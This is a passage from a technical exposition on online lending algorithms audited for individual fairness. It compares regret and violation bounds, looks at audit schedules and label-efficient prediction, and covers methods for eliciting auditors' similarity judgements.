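In the earlier lottery, only the stricter rule treats the employee and the self-employed applicant differently, and it is drawn with probability 0.4. A panel that judged single draws would see a gap of 1 when that rule was drawn and a gap of 0 otherwise, but never the actual gap of 0.40. If the learner cut the stricter rule's probability to 0.1, the gap would shrink to 0.10, which all five members accept, yet they would still all object whenever the lender drew that rule.

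Bechavod and Roth give an extreme case. Two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.2, so the auditor accepts gaps of up to 0.3. One rule approves only the first applicant, and another approves only the second. A policy that uses each rule half the time is perfectly fair to them, because both have a 0.5 probability of approval. But each rule has a gap of 1, so an auditor who looks at single draws objects every time.

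More queries don't help. If the panel judged a thousand draws from this policy, it would object to every one, and the objections would be no evidence of unfairness. The lender could notice from them that half the draws favour each applicant, but it could learn that by counting its own approvals.

The solution in Bechavod's algorithm is to average the draws before querying the panel. In each round, the learner draws R rules and calculates, for each applicant in the batch, the share of those rules that approve her. The panel then judges these shares in a single query.

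1. The 20 applicants arrive.
2. The learner runs the training routine R times with fresh noise and obtains R rules.
3. It calculates 20 approval shares, one per applicant.
4. The panel looks at the shares and reports one pair with a violation, or none.
5. The learner adds the repayment data and the panel's report to its history, which determines the lottery for the next round.

The learner draws the rules after the applicants have arrived, so it needs accurate estimates only for these 20 people and not for everyone who might have applied.

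### A stricter question to allow for sampling error

The shares are only estimates of the true probabilities, so the panel might object to a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Bechavod therefore has the panel use a tolerance of α − ε/2, which is stricter than the α he wants to guarantee. As before, ε is the margin by which the benchmark policy is fairer than required.

In this calculation, let both α and ε be 0.10. (The margin can't exceed the tolerance, so ε = 0.10 wouldn't be possible with α = 0.05.) The panel still applies a tolerance of 0.05, but the guarantee now concerns violations larger than 0.10. If the learner draws enough rules, each share is within ε/8 of the true probability, and each gap is within ε/4, or 0.025. For the employee and the self-employed applicant, with the lawyer pivotal at a distance of 0.30, this has two consequences:

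- A true violation means a gap above 0.40. The estimated gap is then above 0.375, and the panel objects to anything above 0.35, so it can't miss the violation.
- If the panel objects to this pair, the estimated gap is above 0.35 and the true gap is above 0.325. The benchmark's gap is at most 0.30, so the learner really is less fair than the benchmark on this pair, by at least 0.025.

Some objections will concern gaps between 0.325 and 0.40, which aren't violations at the guaranteed tolerance. These objections push the learner to be fairer than the guarantee requires.

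The argument compares three policies at three tolerances, which works only because the lawyer is pivotal for all three policies. Without a monotone rule, an objection to the estimated policy might imply nothing about the true policy.

The number of draws that Bechavod uses is

R = 64 ε⁻² ln(2kT/δ),

where δ is the probability that some estimate, in any round, is off by more than the permitted amount. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, k = 20 and T = 10,000, the logarithm is ln(8,000,000), or 15.9, and R comes to about 102,000. Each round therefore takes about 102,000 optimization-oracle calls and one panel query. If the panel judged every draw separately, the lender would need a billion panel queries over the whole run instead of 10,000.

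Earlier efficient algorithms made T calls per round. Bechavod presents his number as a great reduction, which is true for long runs because R grows only with the logarithm of T. At T = 10,000, the new method makes ten times as many calls as the earlier ones. The two methods break even at about 117,000 rounds, which is more than 13 years of hourly batches. For a million rounds, the new method needs about 131,000 calls per round and the old one a million.

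The comparison is a little unfair to the new method, because estimates from 10,000 draws would be less accurate. By the same formula, they could be off by 0.028, more than twice the ε/8 = 0.0125 that the proof allows. But the constant 64 is larger than necessary. With 32, the estimates would still be accurate to within ε/8, and the learner would need only about 51,000 calls. Halving the margin ε quadruples R.

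### How much weight to put on unfairness

Bechavod and colleagues taught their learner about fairness with artificial training examples. Bechavod puts the gap directly into the loss, the quantity that the learner tries to keep low. When the panel reports a pair, the loss of a policy π in that round is

(errors of π)/k + λ · (gap of π − estimated gap + ε/2),

where both gaps are for the reported pair. When the panel reports nothing, only the first part remains. The weight λ determines how many errors the learner should accept in order to narrow a gap.

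Suppose the estimated gap is 0.40 and λ is 10. The benchmark's gap is at most 0.30, so its bracket is at most −0.05 and it incurs no penalty. The learner's true gap is at least 0.375, so its bracket is at least 0.025 and its penalty at least 0.25. Getting five of the 20 applicants wrong would also add 0.25 to its loss. Narrowing the gap by 0.10 reduces the learner's loss by 1, as much as going from 20 errors to none.

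Bechavod describes the choice of λ as a game. One player picks the policy to keep the loss low, and the other raises λ to make violations expensive. In the published theorem, though, λ has a fixed value from the start, T^(1/4), which is 10 for the lender. The proof shows why. The ceiling on regret grows in proportion to λ√T. The ceiling on bad rounds grows as √T + T/λ, where the second part allows for a learner that is much more accurate than the benchmark and uses this credit to offset violations. With constants omitted, T = 10,000 gives the following:

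| Weight λ | Ceiling on regret | Ceiling on bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | no limit below 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 |

With λ = 1, the learner could violate fairness in every round. Raising λ to 100 leaves few unfair rounds but may greatly reduce accuracy. Setting λ to T^(1/4) makes the upper bounds on unfair rounds and accuracy loss both grow as T^(3/4). A lender that cares more about fairness than accuracy could choose a higher λ without making more panel queries.

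The T^(3/4) rate requires no assumption about the learner's accuracy in rounds without a violation, unlike the √T rate in the corrected paper by Bechavod and colleagues. The guarantee applies to the learner's true policy, which the panel never sees. Bechavod and Roth's guarantee applies to the estimated policy, from which their lender also draws its decisions, so the panel judges the policy in use.

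### Seeing outcomes only for approved applicants

So far, the learner has seen every applicant's outcome. For a lender that sees only the outcomes of approved applicants, Bechavod and Roth count every refusal as half an error, whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

| Decision | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | ½ | ½ |

Refusing an applicant who would repay results in one more error than approving her, and refusing one who would default results in one fewer. In the table, each difference has the same direction but exactly half the size. Regret is therefore also halved, and the learner can minimise it without knowing what the refused applicants would have done.

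To tell whether another rule would have been better, the learner still has to estimate what would have happened if it had approved the people it refused. It does this from the approved applicants, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to get a loan. An approved applicant who had a 20 percent chance of approval counts as five similar applicants. These large weights make the estimates noisy, and the basic regret rate worsens from √T to T^(2/3).

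Bechavod again balances the two ceilings, this time with λ = T^(1/6), or about 4.6, and both grow as T^(5/6). The learner also needs more oracle calls to estimate the weights. The constants in the proof put these at about 51,000 per round, for a total of about 152,000.

The panel's work doesn't change, because its members see the approval probabilities of all 20 applicants, including those the lender refuses. But the ceiling on violations also gets worse, because the learner minimises errors and unfairness together. When its error estimates are less certain, a high weight on unfairness adds more regret, so the learner has to use a lower weight.

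Bechavod and Roth had obtained weaker results for efficient learning in this setting because they enlarged the batch with artificial examples. Their efficient algorithm's regret bound grows with the batch size to the power 11/4, so they can add only T^(4/45) copies, or about two. Both upper bounds then grow as T^(41/45). They also analyse Exp2, a variant of exponential weights that is likewise impractical for large collections of rules. Exp2 achieves T^(4/5), better than Bechavod's T^(5/6).

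Their theorem for the efficient algorithm specifies T oracle calls per round, while its proof uses only T^(38/45), or about 2,400 for the lender's 10,000 rounds. The rate is the same either way. With fewer calls, the older method may need less computing time for a run of this length than the usual comparison suggests.

### The rates compared

The table gives the published upper bounds on the number of rounds with at least one violation. The last two columns omit all constants. In every row, the upper bound on regret grows at the rate shown.

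| Source | Outcomes seen | Who judges | Rate | Bad rounds at T = 10,000 | Rounds until at most 1 percent are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod | all | panel, monotone rule | T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Bechavod and colleagues, efficient algorithm | all | one auditor | T^(7/9) | 1,292 | 1 billion |
| Bechavod and Roth, Exp2 | approved only | panel, share γ | T^(4/5) | 1,585 | 10 billion |
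| Bechavod | approved only | panel, monotone rule | T^(5/6) | 2,154 | 1 trillion |
| Bechavod and Roth, efficient algorithm | approved only | panel, share γ | T^(41/45) | about 4,400 | 3 × 10²² |

The T^(7/9) in the second row is the figure that Bechavod gives for the earlier algorithm.

Small differences between exponents matter greatly in the long run. At T = 10,000, the last rate allows about four times as many bad rounds as the first. But reducing the share of bad rounds to 1 percent takes hundreds of trillions of times as many rounds at the last rate as at the first. Even at the first rate, it takes 100 million rounds, or more than 11,000 years of hourly batches.

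The omitted constants matter even more for a lender of ordinary size. Bechavod's ceiling for the first row also contains the factor (sk)^(3/4)·√(log|H|)/ε, with s and H defined as for Context-FTPL. With s = 10, k = 20, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rules, this factor is about 1,400. The ceiling for a run of 10,000 rounds is then 1.4 million bad rounds, and it drops below the number of rounds only in runs longer than about four trillion. The theorem therefore shows that the lender's share of bad rounds must eventually shrink, but it gives no useful limit for the first 10,000 rounds.

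The learner may perform better than this high ceiling suggests, because the ceiling has to cover the worst possible sequence of applicants and auditors, and nobody has shown that any of these rates is the best achievable. Applicants who resemble one another from week to week should be much easier to learn from.

As with a single auditor, all five results assume a judgement in every round. Bechavod's example is a government lender that "periodically hires panels of auditors", but his algorithm has no rule for rounds without a panel.

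## Auditing only some of the rounds

A lender that hires a panel only occasionally leaves most rounds unaudited. The learner has fewer reports to learn from and may repeat a violation many times before a panel sees it. The size of both effects depends on Q, the number of rounds out of T that the panel audits.

### Asking at random

The closest well-studied problem is label-efficient prediction, which Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997. In each round, a forecaster follows the advice of one of N experts, which can be fixed rules like the lender's. It finds out who was right only if it asks, and it may ask only Q times in T rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, determined the lowest achievable regret up to a constant factor:

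T · √(ln N / Q)

Regret here is at most 1 per round. For three rules and T = 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of 105 if the forecaster asks every time, 331 if it asks 1,000 questions and 1,048 if it asks 100, so asking a hundredth as often multiplies the regret by about ten.

The method is simple:

1. In each round, the forecaster tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability ε = Q/T.
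2. On heads, it asks, sees the loss of every expert and divides each loss by ε. On tails, it records a loss of zero for everyone.
3. It lowers each expert's weight according to the recorded loss, as in exponential weights.

With 1,000 questions in 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.1 and every observed loss counts ten times. If a rule errs in 300 rounds, the forecaster sees about 30 of these errors and records a total loss of about 300. In general, the expected recorded value of a loss ℓ is ε · (ℓ/ε) + (1 − ε) · 0 = ℓ, so the records are right on average for every expert.

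They are also noisier. A recorded loss can be as large as 1/ε, and its square averages up to 1/ε, or T/Q. For a learning rate η, the regret of exponential weights is at most

(ln N)/η + (η/2) · T · (T/Q).

A small η makes the first term large because the forecaster learns slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because the forecaster reacts to noise. The best choice of η gives T√(2 ln N / Q), which is the formula above with its constant included.

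Mitra and Gopalan (2019) point out in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* that dividing by a constant ε is equivalent to changing the learning rate. When the probability of asking is fixed, the random choice of rounds makes the sample representative, and reweighting only keeps the scale right. Reweighting becomes essential when the probability of asking varies between rounds.

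No choice of rounds can beat this rate in the worst case. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, cite the 2005 lower bound as a constant times T√(ln(N − 1)/Q). The limit is statistical, since it takes about 100 answers to notice that one rule errs 10 percentage points less often than another. A forecaster with only 100 answers may keep using the worse rule, which adds 0.1 to its regret per round, or 1,000 over the whole run. To keep regret near √T, it has to ask for answers in a constant share of rounds.

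Far fewer questions are enough if regret only has to become small relative to T. The conference version, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), proves that on the order of (ln T)(ln ln T)² questions in T rounds are enough. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 45 questions in 10,000 rounds and 95 in a million. The average regret then tends to zero, but very slowly.

These results don't carry over directly to auditors. When the forecaster asks, it learns the loss of all N experts, including those it didn't follow, but a panel reports only on the policy it saw.

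### One audit per block

Bechavod's theorem assumes an audit in every round, but a short argument extends it to schedules with fewer audits. The lender divides the T rounds into Q blocks of equal length and keeps its policy fixed within each block. It picks one round from each block at random, has the panel audit that round, and gives the learner only that round's applicants, repayments and report. The learner therefore runs for Q rounds, each with an audit.

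The theorem holds for any sequence of rounds, so it also holds for the audited ones. At most c·Q^(3/4) of the audited rounds contain a violation, where c depends on factors such as the batch size and the tolerance but not on the number of rounds.

The random draw extends this to the unaudited rounds. Suppose a block has ten rounds and its policy would violate fairness in three of them. The audited round is then a bad one with probability 0.3, and ten times 0.3 is three. In every block, the expected number of bad rounds is T/Q times the probability that the audited round is bad. Adding up the blocks gives

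expected bad rounds ≤ (T/Q) · c · Q^(3/4) = c · T · Q^(−1/4).

The theorem's guarantee also fails with a small probability δ, which adds at most δT. If Q equals T, each block is a single round and the bound reduces to the original one.

The same steps work for any method. If at most c·Q^a of Q audited rounds are bad, the expected number of bad rounds among all T is at most c·T·Q^(a−1). For a lender that sees repayments only from the applicants it approved, Bechavod's exponent is 5/6 instead of 3/4. The table omits constants and assumes that T is 10,000, that a panel of five checks all 190 pairs in each audited round, and that each comparison takes ten seconds.

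| Rounds audited | Auditor hours | Bad rounds, all outcomes seen | Bad rounds, approved only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26,400 | 1,000 | 2,154 |
| 1,000 | 2,640 | 1,778 | 3,162 |
| 100 | 264 | 3,162 | 4,642 |

If the lender sees all outcomes, cutting the audits by 90 percent raises the bound by only 78 percent. Extra audits also lower the bound slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many. With 625 audited rounds the bound is 2,000, and the lender has to audit all 10,000 rounds to bring it down to 1,000. If the lender sees only the outcomes of approved applicants, halving the bound takes 64 times as many audits.

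Skipping audits hurts a method more if it would otherwise stop making mistakes. Gillen and colleagues prove a bound on mistakes that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If the T rounds are split into Q blocks with one audit each, that bound is multiplied by T/Q, because each mistake can last for a whole block. Auditing a tenth of the rounds therefore makes the bound ten times larger.

The learner's expected regret over all T rounds is at most T/Q times its regret on the audited rounds, because the best policy that is fair in all T rounds is also fair in the audited ones. With Bechavod's rate of T^(3/4), this bound is again T·Q^(−1/4). A March 2024 version of his paper states a regret of only √T for the same number of violations. With one audit per block, that would become T/√Q, the same dependence on Q as in label-efficient prediction.

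The constant c is as large as before, so the table is useful for comparing schedules but not for predicting how many bad rounds a lender would have. Its figures are upper bounds, so the actual numbers may differ between schedules by more or less than the table shows.

### When a random audit misleads

The calculation assumes that nobody changes the sequence of applicants and panels in response to the audits, and that every round in a block is equally likely to be audited.

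Suppose the panel always audits the first of every ten rounds. If applications in those rounds differ from the rest, all 1,000 audits can be clean while the other 9,000 rounds are bad, and the learner would never receive an objection.

A random draw within each block prevents this, but anyone who watches the panel knows, once the audit has taken place, that the rest of the block will go unaudited. With blocks of ten, that is 4.5 rounds on average. Someone who controls the order of applications could save the difficult cases for those rounds, so that up to 45 percent of all rounds are bad and every audit is clean.

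The lender can close the gap by tossing a coin in every round to decide whether to audit, as in label-efficient prediction, and changing its policy only after an audit. Past audits then don't help anyone predict the next one. The expected number of bad rounds is still T/Q times the expected number among the audited ones, even if applicants react to earlier audits, as long as nobody can foresee the next toss. However, the number of audits will vary, and the lender's costs will vary with it. If the lender plans for 1,000 audits in 10,000 rounds, it will typically end up within about 30 of that number.

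The bound also concerns an average over all possible draws of the rounds to audit. If a block of 100 rounds contains a single bad one, the panel has a 1 percent chance of finding it, and if it does, the learner treats that report as representative of the whole block. For a lender that audits rarely, the audits are therefore less reliable as a measure of any particular period than of the whole run.

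The schedule discards the repayment data from unaudited rounds, which is 90 percent of the data if one round in ten is audited. A real lender would want to use that data, which would probably make its decisions more accurate. But the learner would then no longer face an ordinary sequence of Q audited rounds, so the guarantee would need a new proof.

### Asking when the rules disagree

Asking at random is the best strategy in the worst case, but most sequences are easier. If every rule that has done well so far would make the same decision, the answer is unlikely to change anything. Castro and colleagues use this to ask fewer questions without weakening the regret guarantee.

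Let A be the weighted share of experts that predict "repays" for the current applicant. Castro and colleagues work out the lowest probability of asking that preserves the usual regret bound for exponential weights. It is at most

4A(1 − A) + η/3,

capped at 1, and they use this simpler expression in their algorithm. In the lottery over three rules from the earlier example, rules with a combined weight of 0.8 approve the employee, so A is 0.8 and the forecaster asks about her with a probability of about 0.65. For the self-employed applicant, A is 0.4 and the probability is 0.97. If all three rules agree about an applicant, only η/3 remains, which is about 1 percent for three rules and 10,000 rounds. An answer that had a 1 percent chance of being requested then counts about a hundred times.

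The savings depend on how much better the best expert is than the others. If it beats each of them by at least Δ per round in expectation, the number of questions over T rounds grows roughly as √T/Δ². But the constants are large. For 225 experts, 50,000 rounds and Δ = 0.1, the explicit bound is about 1.9 million questions, far more than the number of rounds.

The evidence for savings at this scale therefore comes from simulations. In each of 50,000 rounds, Castro and colleagues drew a number between 0 and 1 and a label that was more likely to be positive when the number was above 0.5. Each of the 225 experts used a different cutoff. At 0.6, the label was positive 55 percent of the time in the noisier of two settings and 66 percent of the time in the clearer one. Averaged over 500 runs, the adaptive forecaster requested far fewer labels than one that requested a label every round, and its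 regret was only slightly higher. It requested fewer labels in the clearer setting than in the noisier one.

Castro and colleagues also compared the results with the best rates that theory allows for this kind of problem, and found them compatible. At those rates, reducing the average regret per round to a tenth takes the following increase in labels:

| Setting | Always asking | Asking adaptively |
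|---|---|---|
| Noisier | 32 times | 10 times |
| Clearer | 22 times | 4.6 times |

*Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (Huang, Salgia and Zhao, 2019) presents a stricter algorithm, which keeps a set of classifiers that could still be the best and requests answers only for cases on which they disagree. After a fixed number of answers, it removes the classifiers that have done too badly. In expectation, it makes less than half an error more than the best classifier over the whole run.

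The number of labels this takes depends on how many cases are nearly a toss-up. If there are none, it grows as (log T)^2. With an intermediate amount of noise, it grows as T^(2/3) times (log T)^2, and in the noisiest settings it grows almost as fast as T. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm with such low regret can use far fewer labels. They assume that cases come independently from one fixed distribution and that the best possible classifier is among the candidates.

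Stable conditions also help a forecaster that asks at random. Mitra and Gopalan sum the squared deviations of the experts' losses from their averages and call the total the quadratic variation, V. They achieve regret of order √(V·T·ln N / Q), much lower than the general rate if V is much smaller than T. Suppose each of the lender's three rules errs on 15 percent of applicants, and batches of 20 differ only by chance. V is then about 190 over 10,000 rounds. With 100 questions, and ignoring the logarithm, the regret bound is about 140 instead of 1,000.

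Agreement among rules is a much weaker reason not to ask when the question is about fairness. Suppose all the rules with substantial weight approve the employee and refuse the self-employed applicant. A forecaster concerned with errors would hardly ever ask, because the rules agree, yet the gap in approval probabilities is close to 1 and most auditors would object. Accurate rules may well agree on an unfair decision. A lender that wants to use disagreement to reduce the number of audits would have to look for pairs on which plausible views of similarity disagree, which requires some model of the auditors' standard that the theorems on disagreement don't supply.

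### Answers that come before the decision

So far, every answer has come after the decision and could only improve later decisions. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, study queries that a learner makes before it acts. Each query reveals the best action for that round, and the learner takes it. Their example is a platform that moderates posts automatically but can send a limited number to human reviewers.

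The table gives the best possible regret for T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the last column, the learner also finds out after every round how each action would have done.

| Questions | Answer after the decision | Answer before, no other feedback | Answer before, outcomes seen every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 100 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 16 | 4 |

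The formulas are T/√Q for the first column of results, the smaller of T/√Q and T²/Q² for the second, and the smaller of √T and T/Q for the last. Russo and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for both kinds of question they study. Without other feedback, early answers improve the rate only with more than about T^(2/3) questions (464 in this example).

When the learner sees all outcomes, 1,000 early answers reduce regret from 100 to 10, even though they improve only a tenth of the decisions. This happens because regret compares the learner with a single fixed action. In a round with a question, the learner takes the best action for that round, which may be better than the fixed one, and the difference counts as a credit against its regret.

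Let D be the total loss of the best fixed action minus the total loss of someone who picks the best action every time. If the learner asks in a random share p = Q/T of rounds, its regret is at most

(1 − p)·ln N / (η(1 − η)) + (η − p)/(1 − η) · D.

A learner with a high learning rate η adapts quickly but overreacts when the best action keeps changing, which adds about η·D to its regret. The early answers subtract about p·D. The learner can therefore set η = p, adapting much faster than it otherwise could, and the two terms cancel. Its regret is then at most (ln N)/p, or T·ln N/Q, which is about 7 for two actions and 1,000 questions.

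Auditors could also review a batch before the lender sends out its decisions, but the same method wouldn't work for violations. A corrected round has zero violations, which is the minimum, so it can't offset a bad round elsewhere. In the schedule with 1,000 audits, about 178 of the 1,778 bad rounds in the bound are audited, and correcting them in advance reduces the bound to 1,600. The applicants in those rounds would benefit, but they would have to wait for the panel, and the other 9,000 rounds would be no fairer.

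### How few audits could be enough

Nobody has shown that T·Q^(−1/4) is the best possible rate, or even that T^(3/4) is the best with an audit in every round. Bechavod names lower bounds as an open problem and asks how many violations are unavoidable for a learner with sublinear regret. Any policy that doesn't give everyone the same chance risks a violation, since the lender knows neither the auditors' standard nor who will repay.

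Progress on a related problem suggests that T^(3/4) could be improved. Bechavod took his approach partly from constrained online optimization, where a learner picks a point in each round and tries to keep both its losses and its violations of some limit low. According to *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025), a method from 2012 had regret of order √T and total violation of order T^(3/4) for a fixed limit, and by 2017 researchers had reduced the violation to order √T. Even √T may not be the minimum. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) concerns only one algorithm, and it cites a 2026 paper by Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze whose title describes violations below the √T barrier.

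Learners in this field usually find out how far they are over the limit, while auditors report only that some pair is too far apart. When learners know this amount exactly, existing methods keep both regret and violations near √T, even if staying under the limit in one round cannot offset a violation in another. Aggarwal (2026) shows in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* that this can become impossible when the values are noisy.

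His proof compares two situations in which a learner picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns more for higher numbers. In the first, the limit is always 0.5, but the reported excess is randomly 0.3 too high or too low. In the second, the reports are exact, but the limit randomly moves up or down by 0.3. The learner sees the same reports in both. If it stays well below 0.5, it earns less than it could in the first situation, and if it doesn't, it often breaks the limit in the second. Over 10,000 rounds, either its regret in the first situation or its total excess in the second must be at least 1,000, and this minimum grows in proportion to T.

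If the learner knows that the noise follows a fixed bell curve, the minimum grows slightly more slowly, as T(ln ln T / ln T)². Ignoring constant factors, this is 5.8 percent of T for 10,000 rounds and still 3.6 percent for a million. Aggarwal also shows that the learner can keep a running balance low, with rounds below the limit offsetting rounds above it. This suits an energy budget, but treating Monday's applicants more equally than necessary doesn't compensate applicants who are treated too unequally on Tuesday.

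Aggarwal's bounds don't apply directly to panels, because they concern the size of the excess rather than the number of bad rounds, and because the auditors in Bechavod's model never make mistakes. But the bounds do suggest that auditors' errors could matter more than the choice of schedule. If a lender can't distinguish an inconsistent standard from inaccurate reports, more audits of the same kind may not help.

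Other recent results address different questions. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates how much individual fairness increases regret, with no auditors involved. For d ≥ 4 features, its upper bound adds a term of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) to the usual √T. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, the added term is about 3,600, compared with 100 for the usual one. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) does limit audits, but it studies a company that changes its decisions after a single audit. If the company wants to alter 500 decisions and the auditor can monitor only 100, the company can still manipulate at least 400.

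A simple example shows why a lender also needs some minimum number of audits. Suppose each round has just two applicants, one who will repay and one who will default, and the lender can tell which is which. There are 2,000 kinds of pair, and each appears in five consecutive rounds. A separate coin toss for each kind decides whether the auditors consider the two applicants identical or completely different, so learning the answer for one kind doesn't help predict the others.

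With 1,000 audits, the lender never learns the answer for at least 1,000 kinds, which fill 5,000 rounds. If it treats those pairs alike, it makes one error per round, while the best fair policy makes no errors on half of them, so the lender's regret is about 2,500. If it approves only the applicant who will repay, it makes no errors but commits about 2,500 violations. If it does this for half of these kinds and treats the pairs in the rest alike, it has zero regret and about 1,250 violations. No strategy with 1,000 audits can have fewer violations at zero regret, if we ignore the tolerance α.

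The example is consistent with the bound for one audit per block, because it needs a collection of at least 2^2,000 rules and the constant c grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. But it shows that the number of audits has to grow with the number of judgements that the lender can't infer from one another.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for learners that can ask a mentor for help and whose mistakes may be irreversible. In general, any algorithm that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor could avoid every catastrophe. But if the learner can apply an answer to similar cases and knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class, it can ask rarely and its regret still tends to zero.

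## Asking about similarity before deployment

If one answer carries over to many applicants, a lender can ask all its questions before the first round, learn how far apart the auditors consider different applicants, and then check every batch by computer. The answers stay useful when the policy changes, because the lender can use the distance between two applicants to work out whether the auditors would accept a given gap in how the two are treated.

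### Comparisons instead of numbers

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) relies mostly on comparisons, such as whether applicant B or C is closer to applicant A. The method uses as few numerical questions ("how far apart are A and B, from 0 to 1?") as possible, because Ilvento expects them to be hard to answer, and harder as an auditor tries to stay consistent with more earlier answers.

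The method works because a lender can safely underestimate distances. If it believes that two applicants are 0.10 apart when the auditor would say 0.30, it treats them more alike than necessary. This may make its decisions less accurate, but it gives the auditor no reason to object. One way to get an underestimate is to pick a reference applicant r and compare everyone with her. By the triangle inequality,

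|d(r, x) − d(r, x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

If the employee is 0.5 away from the reference applicant and the self-employed applicant is 0.2 away, the two must be at least 0.3 apart.

For a sample of N = 1,000 applicants, the lender proceeds as follows.

1. It picks a reference applicant.
2. It sorts the others by their distance from her, using only comparisons. Finding each applicant's place in the list takes about ten comparisons, or 10,000 in total.
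3. It asks for the numerical distance of the nearest and the farthest applicant in the list. If these differ by more than α, it splits the list in half and repeats this step for each half.
4. It gives everyone in a remaining stretch of the list the distance of the nearest person in that stretch.

This rounds each distance from the reference applicant down by at most α, so no estimated distance between two applicants exceeds the true distance by more than α. A policy that is fair under the estimated distances therefore has no α-violation.

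Ilvento gives the query counts as O(N log N) comparisons and O(max{1/α, log N}) numerical questions. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the second formula comes to about 20, while asking for every distance in the sample would take 499,500 numerical questions. The formula can understate the count because the proof treats 1/α as a constant. If the distances jump at ten places in the sorted list, each jump needs its own search, and the lender has to ask about 70 numerical questions.

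### How many reference applicants

With one reference applicant, the lender can't tell apart two people who are equally far from that applicant. The estimated difference between them is 0 whether they are identical or differ by as much as twice that distance. The remedy is to use several reference applicants and take the largest estimate for each pair. If any reference applicant is within 0.1 of either member of a pair, the estimate for that pair is at most 0.2 too low, apart from rounding.

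The number of reference applicants the lender needs depends on how closely applicants cluster. If a share b of the population is close to a typical applicant, (1/b) ln(1/(bδ)) randomly chosen reference applicants are enough, except with probability δ. In an illustration by Ilvento with points in a square, 31 percent of the points have at least 4 percent of the population within 0.1. For b = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 156 reference applicants. With these figures, the theorem guarantees that the estimates keep half of the true distance only for pairs more than 1.2 apart. The scale ends at 1, so the guarantee covers no pair. Ilvento describes the bounds as conservative and meant to show that good results are possible.

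The number of numerical questions hardly grows with more reference applicants, because the lender can merge the sorted lists by asking whether A is closer to B than C is to D. But the lender needs many comparisons, about 2.7 million for 156 reference applicants and a sample of 1,000, ignoring constants.

The task is much easier if the auditor judges similarity by very few qualities. If she cares only about income and reliability, and her distances behave like distances on a map, three well-chosen reference applicants are enough to locate everyone, using about 35,000 comparisons. Ilvento considers reliance on so few qualities more likely than it may seem, because nobody can compare two entire applications line by line in their head.

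Auditors may also say that a comparison is too close to call. If they can't distinguish distances that differ by less than 0.05, the lender can treat those distances as equal and needs only about 670,000 comparisons for 156 reference applicants. But the estimates can then be off by four times the largest error in the auditor's answers, or 0.2 if that error is 0.05.

This covers only people in the sample. For a new applicant, the lender has to predict how far from each reference applicant the auditor would place her. Ilvento assumes that an ordinary training routine can learn this from a reasonable number of examples. The routine may fail if the auditor responds to something the recorded features don't capture, and Ilvento would take such a failure as a reason to question whether the decisions should be automated at all.

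The triangle inequality can also fail for a panel's majority. In the earlier example, the majority considers A and B identical, and also B and C, but not A and C. If A is the reference applicant, B is at distance 0 and C at distance 1, so the lender concludes that B and C are completely different and that it may treat them as it likes, even though the majority wanted them treated alike.

The lender can avoid this by learning a separate distance for each auditor, as Ilvento suggests for auditors who may later be replaced. Using the smallest of the five distances for each pair then gives each auditor a veto, while using the third smallest requires three auditors to object. The lender could switch between these rules at any time without asking the auditors more questions, but learning five distances takes five times as much work.

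### Asking which pairs to treat alike

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) show people pairs of individuals and offer four answers: treat both the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. They don't try to learn a distance, and the answers needn't be consistent, either from one person or between people.

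A training routine then looks for the most accurate randomized policy that follows the answers closely enough. Suppose 60 percent of the people asked want the self-employed applicant treated at least as well as the employee, but the policy approves him with probability 0.4 and the employee with probability 0.8. The gap of 0.4 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 by 0.3, and multiplying that excess by 60 percent gives 0.18. The lender averages these weighted excesses over all the pairs it asked about and has to keep the average below a chosen limit.

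The guarantee is that this average will be nearly the same for random pairs from the whole population. The bound on the difference depends on the number of pairs judged, the number of individuals in the sample from which the pairs come, and how flexible the lender's rules are. It doesn't depend on the number of people who answer the questions, because their views enter only as weights. Asking 500 people instead of five makes the weights more representative of the community but doesn't tighten the bound.

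The theorem requires very large samples. Suppose the lender uses linear rules on ten features and wants the average in the population to be within 0.1 of the average on the judged pairs, with a 5 percent chance of failure. The lender then needs about 190 million judged pairs and a sample of 7 billion individuals. Apart from logarithms, both figures grow as the inverse fourth power of the permitted difference, so halving it multiplies them by about 16. Rothblum and Yona found the same rate for a known distance.

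Jung and colleagues tested the method on Florida defendants' data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two should be treated equally. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints. Without constraints, the best model made wrong predictions for 32 percent of defendants.

Meeting some students' constraints reduced the model's accuracy much more than meeting others'. For some students, making the model fairer reduced accuracy as quickly as mixing in random guesses would, while for others, unfairness fell sharply with hardly any loss of accuracy. Among students who had chosen about 16 constraints each, error rates at a tolerance of 0.3 differed by nearly 8 percentage points, so the number of constraints doesn't explain all the variation. A model as accurate as the best unconstrained one violated only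 about a quarter of all the students' constraints combined.

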